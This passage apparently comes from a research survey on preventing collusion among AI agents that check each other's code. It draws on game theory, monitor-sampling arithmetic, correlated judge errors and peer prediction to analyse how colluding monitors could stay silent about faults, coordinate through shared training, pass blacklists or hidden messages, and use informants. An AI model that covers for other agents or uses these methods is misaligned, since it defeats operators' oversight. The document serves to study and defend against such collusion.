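| 100 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.500 |

The lottery is barely better than the rota at delaying repayment. Moving from a fixed pair to a rota of ten agents raises the threshold from 0.33 to almost 0.9, and replacing the rota with a lottery adds only 0.015.

The condition for random pairing is equivalent to N ≤ 1/(1 − δ). If δ is the probability that the game continues, 1/(1 − δ) is the expected number of rounds, so a group can sustain pairwise favours if it is no larger than the number of rounds its members expect to play. AI agents may perform hundreds of checks in a day, so a group of ten would be far too small to prevent such favours if its members remembered every check for a month. Wiping their memories about every five rounds would do as much to prevent them as a large increase in the size of the group.

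If the overseer raises the reward r from 1 to 2, random pairing ends pairwise favours in any group of four or more agents when δ = 0.9, but a fixed pair can still sustain them.

The illustration also makes collusion easier to sustain by assuming that every piece of work contains a fault, so every meeting is a chance to repay a favour. If only 13% of the work has a fault, as in the game that Luo and colleagues studied, A gives up the same reward today for favours that come about an eighth as often. At δ = 0.9, a fixed pair could still sustain their silence, but four randomly paired agents could not.

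### If everyone learns who reported whom

The last column of the table differs from the others in one respect: all the agents learn that A reported B, and all of them report A from then on. A no longer has to meet B again to suffer for it. It loses (g − r)/2 in every later round, whoever its partner is, and the condition is

r ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] · (g − r)/2.

Silence can last whenever δ ≥ 1/2, regardless of the group size N, so enlarging the group no longer offers any protection. The other agents lose nothing by retaliating, since each earns r for reporting A. They only need to agree that a report against A does not count as a new betrayal.

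An operator who has to choose between a better lottery and confidential reports should therefore choose confidential reports. Even temporary confidentiality helps. If the operator reveals the monitors' names only after some rounds, and nobody retaliates before then, an agent that starts reporting others can keep reporting everyone it checks until the names are revealed. At δ = 0.9, a delay of nine rounds is enough to make this more profitable than silence.

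Something similar happened on eBay when buyers and sellers rated each other. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the theory, reports that Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels found a high correlation between the two sides' ratings in transactions from 2006 and 2007. Sellers tended to rate buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative, so a cheated buyer had reason not to complain. In 2008 eBay switched to a system in which only sellers receive ratings.

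### Retaliation without names

If the operator never reveals the monitors' names, B finds out that someone has reported its fault but can't tell that it was A. B can still respond by no longer sparing any agent.

Economists call this kind of response community enforcement. They use models to work out when members of a large group will "cooperate", meaning that each gives something up to benefit its partner. In most applications this is desirable, as when a trader delivers the goods it has promised. In mutual monitoring, however, an agent cooperates by staying silent about its partner's fault. This undermines oversight, so a theorem showing that cooperation is impossible is good news for the overseer.

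Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know only their own experience. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, sets out the strategy. Every agent starts out silent, but once it encounters a report, it reports every partner from then on. Those partners then do the same, so a single report spreads through the group and eventually comes back to the agent that made it. For any group size and any prisoner's dilemma payoffs, no agent gains by being the first to report if agents are patient enough.

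Contagion is fast because the number of reporting agents grows roughly exponentially at first. In the illustration with δ = 0.9, the first agent to report in a group of 50 gains 1 and loses about 1.9 in favours, if the contagion follows its average course. Silence could therefore last among 50 agents that don't know each other's names, whereas retaliation by the reported agent alone would sustain it only in groups of up to ten. Wolitzky notes that the threat of contagion is sufficient whenever (1 − δ)·log N is close to zero, which can hold even for very large groups because the logarithm grows very slowly.

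It is less clear that the agents would carry out the threat. Pei considers an agent that encounters a report in the first round. It can infer that few other agents have been affected yet, so it may prefer to stay silent to slow the contagion. Kandori's original strategy overcomes this only if an agent loses a great deal by staying silent towards a reporting partner, and in large groups the loss has to be implausibly large.

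Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, got around the problem by making the punishment milder. After each round, a public random draw decides whether the group declares an amnesty and returns to silence. Ellison sets the chance of an amnesty so that an agent that has seen no reports is just indifferent between staying silent and starting a contagion. An agent that has seen a report then prefers to spread the contagion, because each further report does less damage once a contagion is under way. Ellison also showed that the agents can do without the public draw. They treat the rounds as several separate games, for example one played in rounds 1, 11 and 21 and another in rounds 2, 12 and 22, so that a contagion in one game does not spread to the others.

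If the agents are patient enough, this works for any group size and any payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma type. It also works when there is a small rate of accidental reports. Kandori's version would fail in that case, because a single report ends the silence permanently. Wolitzky calls the realism of such strategies debatable, and a group of coding agents seems unlikely to arrive at them unprompted. But they show that hidden names and random pairing do not always make collusion impossible.

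*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games With Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) goes further by proving that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. This folk theorem holds for practically any game between anonymous players matched at random, without records, messages or a public lottery, even when some pairs meet more often than others. Applied to monitors, it covers arrangements in which all of them stay silent, and also those in which some agents receive more favours than others. But the theorem takes the size of the group as fixed and then assumes that players are as patient as necessary.

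Hiding names may not keep the agents anonymous. *Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb, 2020) showed that anonymous players can sustain cooperation if each can announce a name before every transaction, even though nobody can verify it. An operator that hides the assignment therefore also has to stop the agents from announcing names to each other.

### When some monitors always report

All these results assume that every agent would stay silent if it benefited from doing so. Ellison pointed out that a single "crazy" player who never cooperated would ruin contagious strategies by repeatedly setting off the contagion. In mutual monitoring, a monitor that always reports honestly would play this role.

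Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, turned this remark into a theorem. Their bad apples are players committed to never cooperating. As the group grows, cooperation disappears in every equilibrium, however patient the other players are, if three conditions hold:

- The players are anonymous, so none can treat one partner differently from another.
- The committed action is "pairwise dominant": in any round, a player that takes it does better than a player that doesn't, by at least some fixed margin.
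- The distribution of the number of committed players is "smooth": having n of them is about as likely as having n + 1.

The proof compares two situations that the other agents can't tell apart. Suppose A has been colluding and decides to report every fault from now on. If the group contains six honest monitors, the others will observe exactly what they would observe with seven honest monitors and A still colluding. When six and seven are about equally likely, the group can't make its behaviour depend much on the difference, so A loses very little by switching. It also gains r each time it reports. In any equilibrium, therefore, the colluding agents are hardly ever silent.

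This holds even if the agents can see every past action. The overseer is protected because an agent doesn't know which partner it is dealing with when it decides whether to report.

*Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), the earlier working paper, gives a bound that an operator can calculate. The bound depends on Δ, which measures how much one additional honest monitor changes the probability distribution of the number of honest monitors. If each agent is honest independently of the others, Δ is the probability of the most likely number of honest monitors among an agent's N − 1 colleagues. The colluders' average payoff is scaled to be 0 when everyone reports and 1 when everyone stays silent. With g = 3 and r = 1, this payoff can be no higher than 3Δ.

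Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of being honest. In a group of 1,000, Δ is about 0.04 and the colluders can achieve at most 13% of the gain from full silence. In a group of 100, the limit is 40%. In a group of ten, Δ is 0.39 and 3Δ is greater than 1, so the bound doesn't restrict the gain. In very large groups, the limit depends more on the expected number of honest monitors than on their share. An average of about six limits the gain to about half, while with an average of one the bound again doesn't restrict it.

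The theorem is therefore reassuring for large populations of agents but not very informative about a team of eleven. Small teams still face a simpler obstacle to collusion. If the agents rely on Kandori's permanent contagion, one honest monitor ends the silence for everyone, and a group of ten agents, each with a 10% chance of being honest, has a 65% chance of containing at least one. Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate that, if each additional partner brings the same gain, a group using contagion would do best with about 1/ε members, where ε is the probability that a member is committed. With ε at 10%, colluders would want rings of about ten. An operator can prevent this by not letting agents choose their own partners.

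### Which monitors count as always honest

An always-honest monitor fits the theorem only if it reports faults whatever the other agents do. A monitor trained to report faults may still give way after several rounds of retaliation, and the other agents could wait for that to happen. The monitor must also be able to find the faults. If it misses them because it shares the worker's blind spots, they go unreported and the worker gets its favour anyway.

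Reporting is pairwise dominant only if it also gives an agent a higher payoff than silence. In Luo and colleagues' setting, the reward for following the rule was in effect negative, so an agent had no reason to copy the honest monitors.

The number of honest monitors must also be uncertain. If everyone knows that exactly two of twenty agents are honest, a third agent that acts honestly must be a colluder that has defected, and the group can punish it. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect cooperation to survive when the number is known, though they have not proved it. An operator that adds honest monitors should therefore not reveal how many there are.

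The theorem works well when each agent's honesty is drawn independently, but if all the agents are copies of a single model, either all of them are honest or none is. An agent that is willing to collude can then conclude that the others are too, so the expected number of honest monitors among them is zero. Δ is then 1, its highest possible value, and the bound guarantees nothing. For the theorem to be useful, an operator would have to mix models whose dispositions are at least partly independent.

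### When the agents know whom they are checking

When agents have stable names, as they do in many systems, an always-honest monitor disrupts the exchange of favours much less, because the others can recognise it. Agent A tracks its history with each colleague separately, so it can trade favours with B and C while reporting D, which always reports A. The pairwise strategy behind the threshold δ ≥ (N − 1)/N works this way.

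*Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) examines how much cooperation a group can sustain when players can see their partners' names. Each player again has a fixed, independent probability of being committed to never cooperating, and the size of the group and the players' patience change together. The outcome depends on (1 − δ)N, which is small when each pair meets often compared with how far ahead the players look. If (1 − δ)N goes to zero, pairs can sustain cooperation on their own. If it grows without limit and the players can't talk, cooperation disappears in every equilibrium. If it stays constant, partial cooperation may be possible. The worked threshold for random pairing, δ ≥ (N − 1)/N, puts a limit on the same quantity, since it is equivalent to (1 − δ)N ≤ 1.

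The failure comes from a shortage of information. In a large group, A rarely meets B again, so third parties would have to punish A, and they would first need to find out what A did. Without messages, an agent learns only whether its current partner stayed silent or reported each round. Keeping track of N agents therefore takes a number of rounds proportional to N, so in a large group punishment would come too late to deter anyone.

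Collusion is easier to sustain if partners can exchange messages before each check. Each can pass on a blacklist of agents that have reported a colluder, and news can reach up to twice as many agents after each round. Cooperation is then possible whenever (1 − δ)·log N goes to zero. For 1,000 agents with δ = 0.99, (1 − δ)·N is 10, which suggests that silent agents could not sustain collusion, but (1 − δ)·log N is only 0.07.

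The messages have to be detailed enough to carry information about each individual. If the agents can choose only from a short fixed list of messages, the negative result still holds as long as the group is large enough. So an operator need not ban all communication between agents, but can limit it to a form with a few permitted entries, which leaves no room for a list of names. The simple blacklist also breaks down if an agent discovers that most of its colleagues are honest, and Sugaya and Wolitzky needed a far more elaborate strategy to deal with that possibility.

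Gossip is useful to colluders only if it is true. *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller, 2021) studies when traders will truthfully reveal who has cheated. If both sides of a trade are tempted to cheat, telling the truth is in their interest only when the volume of trade is low. If only one side is tempted, this limit does not apply. Two agents that check each other's work at the same time resemble the first case, and a single monitor checking a worker resembles the second. Honest gossip among colluders may therefore be a greater risk with one-way checks, although the comparison is loose because the worker in one check becomes the monitor in another.

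Colluders could use records instead of gossip to check whether a partner has a history of silence. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) examines very large populations whose members can erase entries from their own records. Members who expect to remain in the population for a long time almost always take the action that benefits them most in the short run. A player that can hide its bad entries never loses standing, and once it has a long good record, it gains little by extending it. For monitors, the short-run action is to report. If the system shows agents each other's histories, letting each monitor hide its past reports would therefore work against collusion.

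A broader condition underlies these results. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, found that cooperation in a large group withstands a few committed defectors only if the others can punish a defector without punishing themselves just as severely. To withstand a few agents that report them, colluders must therefore be able to leave a reporting agent worse off than the average member, which is difficult when names are hidden. An operator could also have people or outside models review the work of any agent that has recently filed a report, so that its colleagues have no opportunity to retaliate.

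### A monitor that serves the colluders

Information about who reported whom can also come from a third party. Sanktjohanser (2020), in *Endogenous Monitoring in a Partnership Game*, considers firms that would like to collude but observe each other's behaviour too poorly to do so. She adds a self-interested monitor that offers to collect information on what each firm did and announce a message to all of them. The monitor chooses how accurate the information will be and sets the price. If monitoring is cheap enough, the firms can collude. She uses the model to help explain cartel agreements in legal industries in the United States and Europe.

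The monitor in this model checks whether the colluders are keeping their agreement. Among AI agents, an overseer with access to confidential reports could do the same if it passed those reports on to the colluders. In the illustration, twelve randomly paired agents with δ = 0.9 are too many to sustain pairwise favours. With an informant, the earlier case applies again, in which everyone retaliates and δ = 0.5 would be enough. Each agent gains 1 more per round from full silence than from universal reporting, and could give the informant up to 0.89 of that before it would prefer to report.

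Sanktjohanser also found that in the monitor's preferred equilibria, the firms earn less as they become more patient. The same happens in the illustration, because more patient agents will pay more to keep the arrangement going. An informant that charges the maximum leaves each agent with (1 − δ)/δ per round, which is 0.25 at δ = 0.8 and 0.11 at δ = 0.9.

This is a reason for an operator to limit what the overseer can reveal, as well as what the agents can tell each other. An overseer could do the same damage without wanting anything in return, for example by posting a summary of the week's reports where all the agents can read it.

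### Copies that act alike

In every model so far, each agent decides separately and stays silent because someone will retaliate if it doesn't. Copies of one AI model may all stay silent even without this threat, because the same training leads them to the same choice.

This could happen, for example, because of what an agent believes about its copies. Suppose two copies check each other once, at the same time, and each expects the other to make the same choice as itself with probability p. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's expects 3p from silence and 1 + 3(1 − p) from reporting. Silence looks better to it if p is greater than 2/3, even though the two will never meet again. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound. The objection is that A's choice does not cause B's, so whatever B does, A gains r by reporting. But an overseer has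 to plan for how the agents actually reason, and rotation would be useless against agents that reason this way.

Copies may also find it easier to settle on one of many possible equilibria. Under the folk theorem, silence, honest reporting and many outcomes in between can all be equilibria among patient agents, but the agents still have to arrive at the same one. Wolitzky mentions that Bowles and Gintis call this the problem of the "missing choreographer", and he knows of no work on whether it gets harder in large groups that play repeated games. People often solve such problems by picking an option that stands out to everyone, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. For example, two strangers who have to meet in a city but cannot communicate might both go to the main railway station.

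Shared training could supply the focal point for copies of a model. If eleven unrelated agents each had an even chance of starting with silence, all eleven would do so about once in 2,000 attempts. If eleven copies each started with silence 95% of the time, all eleven would do so in 57% of attempts. The copies would not need to exchange messages or know each other's names.

Most of the colluding pairs in Cahyono's experiment started colluding without an explicit agreement. They may have coordinated on a focal point, but each agent could instead have learned separately that approving brought better results.

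An operator can separate the two explanations by giving each copy a piece of faulty work to check, with no named partner, no later rounds and a small reward for reporting. An exchange of favours cannot explain a failure to report in that test, so if many copies stayed silent, that would suggest that the cause is the model itself.

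## Calculation: how many monitors are needed, and when their errors are shared

Game theory shows when agents have a reason to cover for each other. An operator who suspects that some agents already do, but doesn't know which ones, may also want to know how many monitors each piece of work needs.

### Drawing monitors by lot

Suppose that 4 of 20 agents collude. They approve each other's faulty work, while the other 16 report every fault in the work they check. A lottery that picks one monitor for a colluder's work from the other 19 agents picks a fellow colluder with probability 3/19, or 15.8%. If it picks two monitors, both are colluders with probability 3/19 × 2/18 = 1.8%. If it picks three, all are colluders with probability 3/19 × 2/18 × 1/17 = 0.1%. A fourth monitor removes the risk, because the worker has only three accomplices.

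These figures assume that a single report stops the work. If the majority of three monitors decides, two colluders are enough to pass a fault, and the probability rises from 0.1% to 5.1%. But if any single report stops the work, colluders can stop honest workers by filing false reports. An honest worker has a 53% chance of drawing at least one colluder among its three monitors, but a 9.7% chance of drawing the two or more needed for a majority. A good compromise is to let one report halt the work until someone has checked the evidence.

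The lottery protects the operator only if the worker has to submit its work before the draw. Suppose a colluder does 100 jobs, each with one monitor. If it learns the monitor's name first, it can cut corners on the 16 or so jobs that a fellow colluder will check and do the others properly, and nobody will report it. If it has to submit first, each fault has an 84.2% chance of reaching an honest monitor. Cutting corners is then worthwhile only if the gain from a fault that passes is more than 16/3 (about 5.3) times the loss from a report. The draw also has to be final, because a colluder that could withdraw its change and resubmit it for a new draw would need only about six attempts, on average, to get a fellow colluder as its sole monitor.

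A colluder has a 15.8% chance of being paired with an accomplice whether monitors are drawn once or again for every job, so the average share of its work that goes to an accomplice is the same. But if the pairing were permanent, a colluder with an accomplice would be safe for good and would soon know it. When a new monitor is drawn after each submission, a colluder can't know as it submits faulty work whether an accomplice will check it.

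These results assume that each agent's willingness to collude is independent of the others'. If all 20 agents are copies of a model that has a 20% chance of being willing to collude, either all of them are willing or none are. The expected number of colluders is still four, but any monitor assigned to a colluder will also be willing to collude, so using all 19 monitors is no safer than using one.

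### Reviewers, witnesses and committees

Scientific conferences face a version of this problem. Reviewers usually bid for the papers they would like to review, and a program then chooses the assignment with the best overall match between papers and expertise. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, cite a computer science conference where reviewers and authors had colluded to bid for each other's papers. Their remedy is a lottery with a limit for each pairing:

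P(reviewer r gets paper p) ≤ Q(r, p).

The organisers choose the limits Q, and an algorithm finds the lottery with the best expected match within them. Reviewers cannot get around the limits by bidding strategically. On data reconstructed from a 2018 machine learning conference, a limit of 50% for every pairing kept 90.8% of the best possible match. A 50% chance of getting the desired reviewer is still much higher than the 1 in 19 chance in an even draw, but an even draw is hard to use when few people are competent to review a specialised paper. AI agents with the same general training are more interchangeable, so an operator can probably make the lottery more even without losing as much match quality.

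Jecmen and colleagues also limit the chance that two associated reviewers get the same paper, because two dishonest reviewers out of three could overrule the honest one. Finding the best random assignment is computationally intractable for arbitrary limits on pairs, but their algorithm finds it efficiently when the aim is to separate members of the same group, such as colleagues at one university. For AI agents, the obvious groups are copies of the same model.

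*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system in which the computers in a network check each other. Each computer keeps a log of its messages that it cannot secretly alter. Other computers, called its witnesses, replay the log on a correct copy of the software and look for differences. One honest witness is enough, because any other computer can verify its evidence. The danger is therefore that all of a computer's witnesses are faulty.

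If a share φ of the computers is faulty, a random set of w witnesses is entirely faulty with probability of about φʷ. The chance that none of the N sets in the network is entirely faulty is then (1 − φʷ)ᴺ. To keep the probability of even one such set below P, the network needs

w = ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ

witnesses per computer, rounded up. With 1,000 computers, 20% of them faulty and P = 1%, this gives eight witnesses. A million computers need only 12. Complete certainty is far more expensive, since it would take 200 witnesses per computer in the network of 1,000.

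Haeberlen and colleagues recommend some turnover among the witnesses when the sets are small, so that an unlucky set doesn't last indefinitely. Rotation is therefore useful even when monitors don't trade favours. Their system also requires that nobody can create extra identities at will. If each of the four colluders among the 20 agents could register under five names, 20 of the 36 names would belong to colluders, and a colluder's chance of a friendly monitor would rise from 15.8% to 54%. Replaying a log works only for software that always gives the same outputs for the same inputs, which language models often don't. An operator can still replay an agent's code and tests, but its judgement is harder to replay.

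Some blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together, draw committees by lot to approve new entries. Because a committee votes, one honest member is not enough. Haeberlen and colleagues note that standard voting protocols of this kind tolerate faulty members only if they make up less than a third. When a committee of n comes from a large network with a faulty share φ, the probability that it reaches that limit is

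Σ C(n, k)·φᵏ·(1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k ≥ n/3,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. For n = 100 and φ = 20%, this comes to about 0.07%. Five witnesses, any one of which can prove a fault, do better, because all five are faulty with a probability of only 0.03%. Evidence that others can check may therefore save an operator a great many monitors.

### When monitors miss the same faults

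So far, an honest monitor has always found the fault. Suppose now that every monitor is honest but misses 20% of faults. If two monitors miss faults independently, both miss the same one 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. In general, if each misses a share q and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss

q² + ρ·q(1 − q).

The correlation ρ is 0 if the two monitors' misses are independent, and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. With ρ = 0.5, both monitors miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of faults. The second monitor then catches only 40% of the faults the first one missed, instead of the 80% it would catch if their misses were independent.

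When monitors' errors are correlated, adding monitors reduces missed faults only slowly. How slowly depends on how the errors cluster. In the beta-binomial, a standard model in which some faults are harder than others for every monitor, eight monitors with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 still miss 4.1% of faults, slightly more than two independent monitors would.

### How similar language models' errors are

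Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right, so a measure of similarity has to correct for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose one called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree by chance on about 65% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

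Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

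*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a set of 14,042 four-option questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, whereas random errors would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. Shared errors lead models acting as judges to overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

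Newer studies measure what this does to panels of monitors. They convert the average correlation ρ̄ between n judges into an effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ̄).

The effective number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/ρ̄, where ρ̄ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, however large the panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine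 agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

Differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall, although some of Kohli's items are ambiguous and people disagreed about them too. By the same measure, the human annotators had 5.8 effective votes.

The most capable models may be the least suited to checking each other, because their errors overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies helped little. Among leading models, the correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading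 models and small, openly available ones was only 0.07.

An operator could therefore benefit more from a weak second monitor than a strong one. If a leading model that is wrong 8% of the time is paired with another leading model, with ρ = 0.56, the formula for two monitors gives a 4.8% chance that both are wrong. If it is paired instead with a small model that is wrong 34% of the time, with ρ = 0.07, the chance falls to about 3.6%. But the operator would have many more disagreements to settle, because the small model would disagree with the first model on about 35% of items, compared with 6% for the second leading model. Simply counting votes would lose the advantage. On this test, a mixed panel of 11 models was right on 91.5% of items by majority vote, slightly less than the three leading models alone, though the mixed panel did better on a second test about safety.

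Other studies also find that voting adds little or no accuracy. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small judges was 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

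Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, because voting can't show that the answer is correct. But a monitor that finds a missing access check can often prove it with a test, and then only one of the 15 needs to find it. For faults like this, how often every monitor fails matters more than the majority's accuracy. Every model failed on 1.6% of the legal questions and 5.1% of Kohli's items.

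None of these correlations comes from code review, so an operator has to measure its own monitors on cases with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set for this and warn against relying on the average correlation alone. If a few judges share a weakness the others lack, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable.

### Paying monitors to agree

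Planted tests reward monitors for matching an answer the overseer already knows. Peer prediction is meant to work without known answers, by comparing the monitors' reports with each other. The idea is that if two monitors examine the same work separately, the truth is the most natural thing for them to agree on.

The simplest version pays a monitor 1 if its report matches another monitor's and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20% of the work has a fault, and a monitor that checks properly is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two careful monitors then agree on 82% of the work. But two monitors that always report "no fault" agree every time, without the effort of checking. Neither gains by starting to check, because its reports would then sometimes differ from the other's.

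*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) improves on this by using reports on many pieces of work. In its simplest form, the scheme rewards two monitors for matching reports on the same piece of work, then subtracts the rate at which their reports on different pieces would match. Monitors that always report "no fault" match just as often on different pieces, so they earn nothing. Shnayder and colleagues prove that truthful reporting earns at least as much as any other strategy, and more than any strategy that avoids the effort of looking.

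The proof assumes that there is only one thing a monitor can observe about a piece of work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that this is rarely so. Students who grade each other's essays can see at a glance how long an essay is. In the same way, two monitors of code could report a fault whenever a change is longer than 100 lines. If half the changes are that long, the average payments before the cost of checking are:

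| What both monitors do | Payment for matching | Payment for matching more than by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Check and report truthfully | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Always report "no fault" | 1 | 0 |
| Report a fault if the change is longer than 100 lines | 1 | 0.50 |

The improved scheme stops monitors from profiting by always giving the same report, but it pays them more for measuring length than for looking for faults. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme can guarantee that the truth pays best if it bases payment only on reports and its operator doesn't know in advance how the monitors' observations are distributed. This is a concern for anyone who uses copies of one model as monitors, because the copies may all report on the same superficial feature without communicating. Copies with a shared blind spot also earn full payment when they miss the same fault, even if they all report honestly.

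Gao and colleagues suggest that a trusted person should evaluate some of the work. The operator pays a monitor for matching the trusted evaluation where there is one, and a flat rate for everything else. In the example, a careful monitor matches a perfect evaluation 90% of the time, and one that always reports "no fault" matches it 80% of the time. If careful checking costs 0.1, a payment of 10 for each match makes it just worthwhile when the trusted person evaluates one piece in ten. A monitor's payment no longer depends on the other monitors' reports, so there is nothing to coordinate on. Gao and colleagues also show that adding peer prediction to this scheme increases the number of trusted evaluations needed, at least for all the applicable peer prediction schemes they knew of.

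They also describe an alternative by de Alfaro and colleagues that resembles a chain of monitors. Trusted evaluators check the students at the top of a hierarchy, and peer prediction rewards each lower level. If the incentives at the top are strong enough, truthful reporting is the only equilibrium. A few trusted checks can support many peer comparisons, but all students have to know their level.

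Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have applied peer prediction to language models. One model, the source, answers a question. A second model, the expert, which may be much weaker, estimates how likely a third model's answer is, first without the source's answer and then with it. The source earns

log P(third model's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(third model's answer).

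If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, the source scores log 3, or about 1.1. An answer that doesn't help the expert scores zero, and a misleading one can score below zero. Qiu and colleagues used these scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that others had trained to deceive. The model recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

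This is the most encouraging evidence that a weak overseer can use strong models to check each other. Qiu and colleagues also prove that, if all the models start from the same beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the group is large and diverse enough. But the proof, like that of Shnayder and colleagues, assumes that each participant has a single private answer to report or distort, so it does not rule out the coordination on superficial features that Gao and colleagues describe.

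### Can capable systems be kept from colluding?

The sampling arithmetic takes the number of colluders as given. Researchers have long disagreed about whether that number can stay small once AI systems are more capable than people. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that it can, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates his argument with comments from 2025.

Drexler argues that advanced AI need not take the form of entities with their own aims, and he rejects the picture of humanity facing a united group of AIs. People can divide a large task among many systems. Some compete to propose plans, others look for flaws, specialised agents carry out the steps and others monitor them, while people choose which plan to follow. He then asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for self-interested systems. Collusion is easier among a few similar actors that communicate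 freely, decide repeatedly, can see each other's actions and know that these conditions hold. It is harder when there are many different actors with opposed objectives, few channels between them and only one decision each, and when a single defector can ruin the plan.

Drexler's main practical point is that good engineering produces the second set of conditions anyway. Developers want several competing proposals and critics with different training, any of which might expose a deception. They limit the connections between components to avoid unwanted dependencies. A fixed model applied to a series of separate problems also has no history with the other systems. He concludes that systems nobody trusts individually can give trustworthy answers together, including answers about AI safety.

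Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence. They expect AIs to collude if they are "smart enough to matter". They compare mutual monitoring to a few children governing a city of sociopaths and rewarding anyone who informs on a plot, which works only until the sociopaths can take the children's treasure chest for themselves. If people can't get one AI to do good work, Yudkowsky and Soares see little reason to expect more from several, since each added AI creates new ways to fail. A monitor has to be clever enough to understand the other AIs' tricks, but not so clever that it becomes dangerous itself.

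They think the temptation to collude would be greatest when people use AIs to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems want what people intend. A misaligned AI that helps to solve it gives up its chance of controlling the future, so it has a strong reason to look for partners. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* adds that AIs may have ways to trust each other that people lack. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them. People could not take part in such deals because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one.

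Much of the disagreement is about information. Drexler relies on operators to restrict what the systems can communicate to each other and the information they have about their situation. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people can do this with minds better than their own, and they point out that separately trained models can already send each other hidden messages. Two systems with unrelated goals might still make a deal, since both can gain by dividing what they take. Drexler would give some systems the task of defeating the others, and give none of them the history or the channels that a deal would require.

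The two sides also have different systems in mind. Drexler's argument is strongest for systems that answer one question and keep no memory of it. A team of agents that checks its own code for weeks is closer to the conditions he lists as favouring collusion, because it is small, its members are often copies, and they interact repeatedly. The measured error correlations also suggest that models from different companies are less diverse than he would want, although models can make the same mistakes without having the same goals.

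In terms of the lottery, Drexler thinks an operator can keep the colluders to about 4 in 20 and ensure that one honest monitor is enough to stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the number of colluders to approach 20 in 20 as capabilities grow, at which point no draw of monitors would help. Honest monitoring by weaker models would not refute their prediction, because it concerns systems capable enough to succeed.

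## Experiments and field studies with people who rotate

Economists have studied rotation among people in laboratories and in workplaces such as banks and customs offices. In most of these studies, monitors and workers never swap roles. The results therefore show what happens when a monitor and a worker stop meeting each other, but are less informative about agents that take turns as monitor.

### Bribing a stranger

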